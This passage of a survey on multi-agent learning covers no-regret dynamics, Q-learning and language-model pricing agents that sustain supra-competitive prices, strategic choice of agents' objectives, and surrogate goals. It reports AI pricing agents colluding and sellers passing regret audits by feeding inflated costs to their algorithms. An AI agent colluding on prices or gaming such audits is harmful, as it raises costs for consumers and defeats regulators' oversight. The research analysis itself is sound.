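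Milionis and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on speed. They show that in some games, no continuous, deterministic rule that computes the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed six-sided loop. The proof uses the fact that the loop has a hole, unlike the space of all mixed strategies, to show that the loop cannot attract play from every starting point. A similar result holds for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it covers a set of games too large to dismiss as isolated exceptions.

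The theorem does not cover rules that use chance or remember past play, and some random rules reach approximate equilibria almost surely. Most reinforcement learning involves random sampling, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that the exact version of the theorem also depends on a game with numerical coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence. In games without the coincidences, a player can converge by picking one Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it, but the player must find the equilibrium before taking the first step. They conjecture that no rule whose steps are easy to compute can converge to Nash in every game unless all the problems in the class PPAD are also easy to compute. This conjecture remains open.

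*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games that have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. When there are more than three players, no simple rule finds such an equilibrium in all of these games, but one simple rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of them if there are many players relative to the number of actions. Under this rule, each player sometimes repeats its last action and otherwise plays a best response.

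### Equilibria made of bad actions

Coarse correlated equilibrium can also be too permissive. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example that works like this. Two agents each earn 1 if they go to the same one of two meeting places and 0 otherwise. Each place has a free road and a toll road, and the toll is 0.2. Taking the toll road is strictly dominated, because the free road to the same place always earns 0.2 more. If the agents alternate between the two places together, always by toll road, each earns 0.8 per round. Always taking the free road to one place would have earned an average of only 0.5, because the other agent is there half the time. Both agents therefore have negative regret, even though they play only strictly dominated actions.

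No agent plays a strictly dominated action in a correlated equilibrium. An agent told to take a toll road, for example, would do better to take the free road to the same place. Many common learning rules avoid such actions too. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a wide class of no-regret rules stops using them, and note that their main result extends to exponential weights.

They also describe a game with three actions per player in which repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves a single outcome, but which has another coarse correlated equilibrium. This contradicts Kolumbus and Nisan, who treat the surviving outcome as the only coarse correlated equilibrium of every such game. That is true when each player has two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Predictions about larger games therefore have to specify the learning rule, since "no regret" alone may allow almost any outcome.

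### Markov games

In a Markov game it makes less sense to hold the others' moves fixed, because a different action would have led to different states, where the others would have moved differently. One remedy is to treat each complete policy as a single action. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) notes that in games with a tree of successive moves, agents that minimise regret over complete plans still approach the coarse correlated equilibria. But the number of policies makes this difficult. An agent that chooses among 15 prices in each of 225 states has 15²²⁵ deterministic policies, a number with 265 digits.

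The V-learning algorithm of Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu (2021) avoids the list of policies by running a no-regret rule separately in each state. In games with a fixed number of steps, agents that use it approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the experience they need grows with the size of the largest individual action set, not with the number of joint actions. The equilibrium policies may depend on the history of play and on shared randomness. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed that in two-player discounted games, it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose policies depend only on the current state. Reinforcement learning usually trains policies of this kind, so the weaker concept largely loses its computational advantage there.

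### Q-learning agents that set prices

Pricing is the most thoroughly studied test of these ideas. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let learning algorithms compete as sellers and found that they consistently charged more than the competitive price, without communicating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, replicated the basic version, in which two firms repeatedly choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each unit costs a firm 1, and firm i sells

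qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The Nash equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.473, and the price that maximises joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.925. Restricting the firms to these two prices gives the following profits for one of them:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.925** | 0.337 | 0.118 |
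| **Firm charges 1.473** | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the high price as cooperation. No-regret learners would end up at the low price.

The agents in the experiment use Q-learning, which does not guarantee vanishing regret here. Each agent keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for charging price a in state s, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. After earning profit r and moving to state s′, it updates one entry:

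Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. An agent usually picks the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Because the state includes the rival's last price, the table can hold a rule such as "charge the low price after an undercut". The most profitable single undercut from the monopoly price is to about 1.66, which earns 0.41. A threat to revert permanently to 1.473 deters it whenever δ is above about 0.39, so these agents are patient enough for the threat to work.

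Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), where π is average profit, π_N the profit at the Nash price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. Their agents reached about 85%, or a profit of 0.32 per round in this example. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to collude, with a finite punishment phase followed by a gradual return to cooperation.

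### Learned punishment or too little exploration

A punishment strategy that makes deviation unprofitable would be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as grim trigger is. According to Hadfield and Koh's summary, Abada and Lambin (2023) propose a different explanation, that the agents stop exploring too early and that forcing them to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level. As random choices become rarer, an agent visits fewer combinations of prices, so many entries in its table are based on a few old observations. The agent can miss a profitable undercut because it hardly ever tries it under current conditions.

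If prices drop after a forced undercut and then recover, this does not prove that the agents have learned an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are neither can produce the same pattern. Establishing an equilibrium requires checking every possible deviation, which they managed only for agents with two prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a way to do it for 15. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents and then switched learning off. A forced undercut had the familiar effect. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, both prices recovered in 98% of pairs, and the undercut lost money overall in 92%. With learning off, each agent faced a partner with a fixed rule, so the researchers could compute the exact best policy against it. That policy earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's own. Both agents were already playing a best response in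 only one pair. So the pairs deter a single undercut followed by a return to the old policy, but in almost all of them at least one agent could earn more by switching to another policy, which means they are not in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

They report other evidence of varying strength. A forced price increase also made the rival cut its price, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A price cut seems an odd punishment for a price increase, although a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed path. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible states eventually led back to the same cycle of prices, so play would have recovered from any disturbance. But two agents that punish briefly and then forgive could also return to the same cycle from every state, so the recovery isn't evidence for or against punishment.

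They also tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. On an index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 with agents from other pairs. When they faced a scripted grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four rounds and set off its permanent punishment. Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their agents and let them keep learning, and profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. Each agent had learned to play with one particular partner, so an analyst who fitted preferences to its behaviour in that pair would predict its play with others badly.

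Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, with very small losses elsewhere. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this is compatible with their own results, because the earlier check appears to have covered one-step improvements while theirs covers whole plans. In their main experiment, they also trained every pair for a fixed number of steps, with regular restarts from random prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained without restarts until the policies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs in the original way, the average gain from the best policy fell to 10.4%. The training procedure seems to account for part of the gap, though five pairs are too few to show how much.

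Other algorithms may learn real punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses more advanced learners in the same market and reports that in some runs they reach collusive prices with mutual best responses, much faster than Q-learning does. In the simpler market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Q-learning converged to a rule that punishes a deviation for only one round. Whether learned high prices form an equilibrium seems to depend on the algorithm and the game.

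### High prices without threats

Some algorithms keep prices high even though they have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. Hartline attributes this to statistical mistakes, such as treating profits as independent draws from a fixed distribution when a rival is also learning. Asker and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a memoryless Q-learner. The version that learned what every price would have earned ended at competitive prices, while the version that learned only from the price it had charged ended above them. Regret explains the difference, because the second version never learns how much more another price would have earned.

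*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with an even simpler method, in which a seller fits a demand curve and then picks the best price for it. Suppose the fitted curve leaves out the rival's price. If both sellers happen to raise prices together, each loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. Each therefore estimates that demand barely responds to price, and keeps its price high.

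No-regret learning does not guarantee competitive prices either, unless the other seller also competes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then optimises against it. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, even if the second seller can only draw prices from a fixed distribution and so cannot threaten the first. The first seller keeps responding well to the prices it sees, and when the second seller's prices are high, its best response is to price fairly high too. Both sellers pursue their own profit, and neither punishes the other.

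### Language models and petrol stations

Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, but large language models can set prices without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language-model agents to maximise a firm's profit and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose above that level. Their analysis suggested that the agents' concern about starting a price war partly explains the high prices, and Hartline therefore groups the experiment with Calvano's, among algorithms that learn collusive strategies. The experiment used models from 2024, so the exact prices are weak evidence about current models, but the effect of wording is relevant to any claim that such an agent has one fixed set of payoffs.

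The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts the finding by Assad and colleagues (2024) that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. The margins rose gradually, which is consistent with algorithms that need time to learn. The researchers could not observe adoption directly, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. If the software merely helped stations read demand better, a lone adopter should also have gained, so the results suggest weaker competition. They cannot distinguish learned punishment from shared statistical mistakes, because researchers do not get to switch off learning at real stations and force one to deviate.

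It is also unclear how far the laboratory results apply to real markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms learn by themselves, so most apparently do not. Theory and experiments with people both indicate that collusion is harder with more firms, and most of the simulations have only two. Finer price grids also reduce collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200. Sellers may also use different algorithms from one another. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which a neural-network version of Q-learning exploited the slower tabular version instead of colluding with it.

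### Auditing prices for regret

Since similar prices can come from threats, mistakes or one-sided commitment, Hartline and colleagues propose a test that ignores how the prices arose. They call a seller competitive if its swap regret vanishes. Any seller can meet this standard on its own, and a regulator can check it from market data without seeing the source code. With high probability, their statistical test passes sellers whose regret is below a chosen target and fails those with more than twice that amount. Halving the target requires about four times as much data. They prefer swap regret to ordinary regret because ordinary regret allows the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include worse outcomes for consumers. A rival may be able to steer an ordinary no-regret learner towards those outcomes.

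Such a test differs from current competition law, which looks for explicit agreements. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) also criticises the law's focus on overt communication, arguing that learning algorithms inevitably exchange information through the market.

The audit has to measure regret in terms of the seller's profit, which depends on costs that the regulator may not know. The test therefore uses whichever costs make the seller's regret smallest. In a simulation with Q-learning agents, Hartline and colleagues found that sellers can pass this test while charging high prices. If two sellers with low costs settle on prices that would be competitive for sellers with higher costs, the auditor infers the higher costs and passes both.

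## Choosing an agent's objective as a strategic move

A seller could pass that audit by giving its pricing algorithm inflated cost figures. The algorithm would then price competitively, but based on false costs. Principals often have reason to give an agent a reward that differs from their own payoff. Such a reward may earn the principal more because the other agents respond to what its agent does.

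### The preference-selection game

In Hadfield and Koh's preference-selection game, principals first choose their agents' reward functions, and the agents then bargain over a surplus. The model equates an agent's reward function with its preferences, so it assumes that training works as intended. Solving the game means working backwards, first finding what the agents would do under each combination of preferences, and then finding which preferences each principal would choose knowing this.

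Suppose two principals have 10 units to divide, and both get 0 if their agents fail to agree. Principal 1 can make its agent act as if failing to agree were worth d₁, and principal 2 can do the same with d₂. If a deal is possible, each agent gets its d and they split the rest equally. Principal 1 then receives

d₁ + (10 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Agents that share their principals' preferences have d₁ = d₂ = 0, and each principal gets 5. But principal 1 gains half a unit for every unit it adds to d₁, until d₁ + d₂ exceeds 10 and no deal satisfies both agents, so its best response is d₁ = 10 − d₂. Every pair that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium of the first stage, whether the split is 5 and 5 or 9 and 1.

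It is also an equilibrium for both principals to choose 10, although neither gets anything. If one agent holds out for all 10 units, the other principal cannot get more than 0 whatever it chooses. Principals can also end up with nothing by accident, for example if each chooses 6 in the hope that the other has chosen 4. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom, in which principals who are free to shape their agents' preferences destroy the surplus.

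### Strategic delegation

Thomas Schelling pointed out as early as 1960 that bargainers can gain an advantage by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from their own. According to Hadfield and Koh, a common theme in later work is that principals want a delegate who is less desperate to reach agreement, like the agents with a high d above. Practical constraints limit which preferences a principal can induce in a human delegate, but these constraints are weaker for AI agents.

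John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the idea to firms whose owners hire managers. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales, and the best mixture depends on how rivals respond. When firms compete by choosing quantities, an owner gains by rewarding sales, because the manager produces more and rivals cut back. When firms instead sell differentiated products and compete on price, an owner gains by penalising sales, because the manager charges more and rivals raise their prices too.

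Delegation can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that principals can achieve this with contracts that both sides observe. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how such a contract could work. Each principal gives its agent a target of 3, and the agent gets no extra satisfaction from exceeding it:

| Agent's utilities | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
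|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Content with 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the opponent cooperates with probability p, an agent that is content with 3 expects 3p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) from defecting, so it is willing to cooperate only if p = 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between two such agents. If Row's principal switches to an agent that sometimes defects, Column's agent sees the change and defects, so Row's principal gets at most 1. If Row's new agent always cooperates, its principal gets at most 3. Neither principal can gain by changing its agent's preferences.

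This cooperation is somewhat fragile because the agents are indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and exploiting it, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A stronger aversion to exploiting cooperators would remove the indifference but make the agents exploitable. The agent that assigns lone defection a payoff of 2 will cooperate with any opponent that cooperates at least half the time, so the other principal could profit by choosing an agent that defects slightly less than half the time.

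### Reporting false costs to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan study principals who choose what to tell their own learning agents. In their meta-game, each principal enters a parameter, such as its production cost, into a regret-minimising agent. The agents play a game repeatedly, each trying to maximise the payoff implied by its declared parameter. Each principal earns the average payoff under its true parameter. Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game manipulation-free if truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium among the principals.

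The principal of a no-regret agent may gain by misreporting its objective to the agent. Regret is measured with the other players' moves held fixed, but the principal's report can change those moves.

Their main example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Two firms produce q₁ and q₂ at a true cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 − (q₁ + q₂). In games of this type, the average play of no-regret agents approaches the unique Nash equilibrium under the declared costs.

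If the firms declare costs x₁ and x₂, agent 1 maximises q₁ · (1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁). Setting the derivative to zero gives q₁ = (1 − q₂ − x₁)/2, and agent 2's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations gives

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

If both firms report the truth, each produces (1 + 1/2 − 1)/3 = 1/6. The price is 2/3, so each firm earns 1/6 per unit and its profit is 1/36.

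Now let firm 1 choose x₁ while firm 2 still reports 1/2. The formulas give q₁ = 1/2 − 2x₁/3 and q₂ = x₁/3. The price is 1/2 + x₁/3, which exceeds the true cost by x₁/3. Firm 1's true profit is therefore

(1/2 − 2x₁/3) · x₁/3 = x₁/6 − 2x₁²/9

The derivative, 1/6 − 4x₁/9, is zero at x₁ = 3/8. Firm 1 then produces 1/4, firm 2 produces 1/8, and the price is 5/8, so firm 1 earns 1/4 · 1/8 = 1/32. Firm 1's agent produces too much for the price it faces, but the other agent cuts back enough to make up for this.

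Firm 2 can do the same. For any pair of reports, firm 1's true profit is

(1 + x₂ − 2x₁) · (x₁ + x₂ − 1/2)/9

Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives the best report, x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4. In a symmetric equilibrium, x = (2 − x)/4, so both firms report 2/5. Each produces (1 − 2/5)/3 = 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each earns 1/5 · 1/10 = 1/50.

| Declared costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
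|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |
| 5/8 and 5/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/32 and 1/32 |

The principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. Each gains by understating its cost, whichever of these reports the other makes, but when both do so, both end up with less than if they had been honest. They would do best together by overstating their costs at 5/8, as the seller at the start of this section did, but either could then gain by lowering its report. Customers benefit when the principals understate their costs, because the price falls.

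Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, with two firms and linear costs and demand, the price in an equilibrium of the meta-game is never higher than under honest reports. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. The firm with lower costs can sometimes earn more by reporting a cost so low that it drives the other firm out. Honesty is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs, which leaves them nothing to understate.

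### When misreporting helps both sides

Misreporting does not always hurt the principals as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan show this with a game in which one player has a dominant strategy. The following payoffs have the same structure:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is dominant for Row, and Column's best response is Left, so honest principals get 2 each. Row's principal would rather commit to Top, since Column would respond with Right and Row would get 3. But an honest agent will not play Top, because Bottom always gives Row 1 more.

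Suppose Row's principal tells its agent that Top against Left is worth 5 instead of 1. The declared game then has a single equilibrium, in which Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. By the true payoffs, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2.5, so the misreport helps both. If Row's principal reports higher and higher values, Column plays Left even less often and Row's true payoff approaches 3.5. Column's principal can respond by declaring a value just under 4 for Left against Top, so that Row's agent nearly always plays Top. The true payoffs then approach 3 for Row and 4 for Column, and neither principal can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report.

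Their theorem generalises the first step to any two-player game in which one player has a dominant strategy but would reach a different outcome by committing first and letting the other player respond. If principals in such a game can misreport enough of their payoffs, honesty is not an equilibrium, because the principal with the dominant strategy has an incentive to lie.

In games like matching pennies, the principals' misreports leave their true payoffs unchanged at equilibrium. In one variant, Row wins 2 if both coins show heads and Column wins 3 if only its own coin shows heads. Every other win is worth 1, and every loss is -1. With honest reports, Row averages 1/5 and Column 1/3. Row can raise its average to 1/3 by reporting its prize as 1, and Column can also gain by misreporting. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, Row reports 3 and Column reports 1/3, but their true payoffs are still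 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that equilibrium misreports leave true payoffs unchanged in every two-by-two game of this type, so an analyst who saw only the reports would get the preferences wrong but the principals' payoffs right.

### Auctions between learning agents

In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan study repeated auctions in which regret-minimising agents bid for their principals. They find that principals prefer to tell their agents their true values in first-price auctions, but can gain by misreporting them in second-price auctions. This reverses the usual incentives for people who bid directly. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so human bidders usually bid less than the item is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and nobody can do better than to bid their true value.

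The losing agent's behavior roughly explains the difference between the two auctions. In a first-price auction, the losing agent keeps trying to win at any price below its declared value, so the winning agent has to learn to bid about that much. The winner's price therefore depends on the rival's report and not its own, the same property that makes honesty optimal in the textbook second-price auction. When learning agents bid under second-price rules, every losing bid earns 0, so an agent that keeps losing has no reason to raise its bids all the way to its declared value. The winner may then pay much less than the loser's value. A principal with a slightly lower value than its rival can therefore profit by inflating its report, since its agent would win and could still pay less than the item is worth to the principal.

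### Observability, commitment and adaptation

A false report raises a firm's profit only if the other firm responds to it. Suppose the two Cournot firms meet once, and firm 2 cannot see firm 1's report. Firm 2 expects an honest report, so it produces 1/6. If firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its agent responds by producing 11/48 and earns about 0.024. An honest report would have earned 1/36, or about 0.028. Firm 1 loses profit because it produces too much and firm 2 does not cut its output.

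In the older literature, rivals respond to a manager's contract because they can read it. The agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's meta-game never see one another's reported parameters. They adapt to each other's past moves, so a report affects the rival through the play it produces. Repeated adaptation substitutes for observing the report, but only if the report stays fixed long enough for the other agent to learn.

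Firm 1 may find it hard to stick to the false report. Once firm 2's agent has cut its output to 1/8, firm 1 can switch to an honest report, produce 3/16 and earn about 0.035, compared with 0.031 from the false report. The gain lasts only until firm 2's agent adapts, and then both firms are back to earning 1/36. If firm 2's principal expects the switch, it has no reason to let its agent cut output. AI agents are attractive as delegates partly because they are flexible, but their preferences are harder to rely on when developers can retrain a model or edit its instructions quickly and in private.

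Cooperation between agents that are content with 3 has the same weakness. If Column cannot see a change in Row's agent, Row's principal can switch to a self-interested agent and earn 4 against Column's cooperating agent. Publishing the training reward would only partly solve this problem, because an agent's preferences can differ from its reward, as they did in CoinRun.

Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a gradual form of commitment called disarmament. The players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has completed its last step before taking the next one. With AI agents, each side could commit a few lines of code at a time. Determining whether this process can reach a good outcome is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If players can also rule out particular ways of randomising, they can always reach cooperation, by a version of the folk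 theorem.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The aim so far has mostly been to move the rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask whether principals can instead change their agents' objectives so that nobody can end up worse off, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the agents play the game Γ as given, and let Γˢ be a game with different objectives and fewer actions. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty,

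uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal i

where uᵢ is the principal's own payoff and not the objective that it gives its agent.

In their main example, two countries want the same desert, and each sends a commission to deal with the matter. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, and can bring an army or come unarmed. An unarmed country is at the mercy of an armed one, so bringing an army is strictly dominant. That leaves this game:

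| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand, there is a war. Each country would like the other to yield, and the game does not determine which one will. The countries could instead tell their commissions to come unarmed but to treat two conflicting demands as being as bad as war. The commissions then face the same table of numbers and should play it the same way. But if both demand, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and the countries' other payoffs stay the same.

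The benefit of the new instructions depends on how the commissions play. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands with probability 1/4, so war breaks out 1/16 of the time. Each country then expects 0.75, which the new instructions raise to 1. If one commission always yields, the change makes no difference. The countries can agree to the change without estimating any of these probabilities.

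The argument assumes that removing a strictly dominated action does not affect how the agents play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and a positive affine transformation of each player's utilities. The principals' instructions have to depend on each other, because if only one country came unarmed, it would lose to the other's army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals who can write instructions that refer to each other's, as in program equilibrium, can sustain any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided that default play gives each principal at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

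Many games have no harmless substitute for the bad outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let agents play for tokens, with a commitment to take particular actions and make payments once the token outcome is known. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve:

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
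|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each token payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the strategic structure is the same. If each player expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 by default, and both will reject an agreement to take turns daring, which averages 3. Both can accept the token game because it improves on the default whatever they expect. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that adding payments and similar commitments made such improvements more common and larger.

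Another approach keeps the agents' objectives fixed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs renegotiate by replacing an inefficient outcome with one that is better for both whenever their default choices fail to coordinate.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements designed for threats. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal does not care about, in the hope that threats will target it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

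*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat by Alice against Bob, who has an AI agent acting for him. Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob makes his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements, so she can now threaten to burn the money instead.

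Suppose the market is worth $200 to either of them and the advertisements would cost Bob $500. His agent gives in with probability g, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's expected gain | 200g − 100(1 − g) | 200g − 100(1 − g) |
| Bob's expected loss | 200g + 500(1 − g) | 200g |

If g = 0.6, Alice expects to gain $80 from either threat. Bob's expected loss falls from $320 to $120. He loses the market just as often, so the surrogate goal reduces his loss only when Alice carries out a threat.

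For a surrogate goal to work, the surrogate threat must cost Alice as much as the original, Bob's agent must respond to both in the same way, and Alice must believe that it will. She also needs a reason to prefer the surrogate threat, since the two are worth the same to her. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but this could backfire if Alice fails to notice the surrogate goal and threatens to advertise anyway. However, Bob doesn't have to work out how likely Alice is to make a threat, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. The scheme also doesn't hurt Alice, whereas a commitment never to give in would.

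Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the original. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an original threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and compared four methods. Just explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than the two best alternatives. One was fine-tuning the model to respond to the surrogate threat as it had responded to the original. The other used three separate prompts to have the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the original threat, and respond to the translation.

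These two methods worked about equally well. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, because it passed scenarios without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged. It also keeps the fact that the threat is harmless to the principal out of the model's input when the model decides. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, so they are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning would work on current models. Bob needs the model's responses to match, and he also needs Alice to believe that they will.

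### When surrogate goals fail

Once threats are harmless, Bob's expected loss is 200g, so he has an incentive to make his agent tougher and reduce g to zero. If Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening to run advertisements. Bob therefore has to commit to an agent that is as willing to give in as it would have been without the surrogate goal. The same problem affects his other decisions, such as which agent to deploy and whether to support a ban on hostile advertising. It is less serious if the agent's behaviour is already fixed, or if the agent will make all the later decisions itself. Where many principals deploy agents and threateners can't tell them apart, competition may favour the principals who cheat.

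Another difficulty is private information. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows what each threat would cost to carry out, including damage to its reputation, but whose target does not. Suppose that g = 0.35, that advertising would cost Alice either $80 or $120, including the damage to her reputation, and that burning money would cost her $100. If advertising costs $80, she expects to gain $18 by threatening it and only $5 by threatening to burn money, so she ignores the surrogate goal. If advertising costs $120, she expects to lose $8 by threatening it, so without the surrogate goal she would leave Bob alone. With the surrogate goal, she threatens to burn money because she expects to gain $5.

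The assumption that trained agents play equivalent games in the same way is also an empirical claim. Wording affected prices in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment, and a surrogate threat must be worded differently from the original. An agent might treat "I will burn $100" as a joke even if its instructions give both threats the same payoffs. Tests like the one with 101 scenarios can reveal such differences, but only for the kinds of threat they include.

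Principals may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. The two countries could replace war with an equal division of the desert or with giving all of it to one of them, and each might insist on the version it prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is a real bargaining problem, but argue that a principal can benefit without solving it. It can instruct its agent to accept any improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In a dispute like this, every such proposal removes the war, so even a country that accepts the other's proposal gains whenever war would otherwise have broken out.

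## Preferences that change through selection, retraining or the agent's own choice

A preference can spread even if nobody chose it for its strategic effect. If agents that have it do better than others, and people keep or copy the agents that do well, it becomes more common. Economists developed the theory of this process for human preferences, which change slowly and which nobody can edit, but trained agents' preferences can change quickly, and the agents may have some influence over the change.

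### Selection acting on preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Each individual acts on its own preferences, but its material payoff, an objective result such as food or money, determines how many successors it has. The individual need not care about this payoff.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes the usual test of whether a preference is stable. A small share ε of entrants with a different preference joins a population that shares the original one. Everyone plays an equilibrium given those preferences, and the test compares the two groups' average material payoffs. The original preference is stable if its holders earn strictly more than the entrants in every such equilibrium when ε is small. It is unstable if some kind of entrant, however rare, earns more in at least one equilibrium.

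*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that which outcomes survive selection depends on whether players can see each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not all earn more by switching together to another strategy. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone would earn less, is stable.

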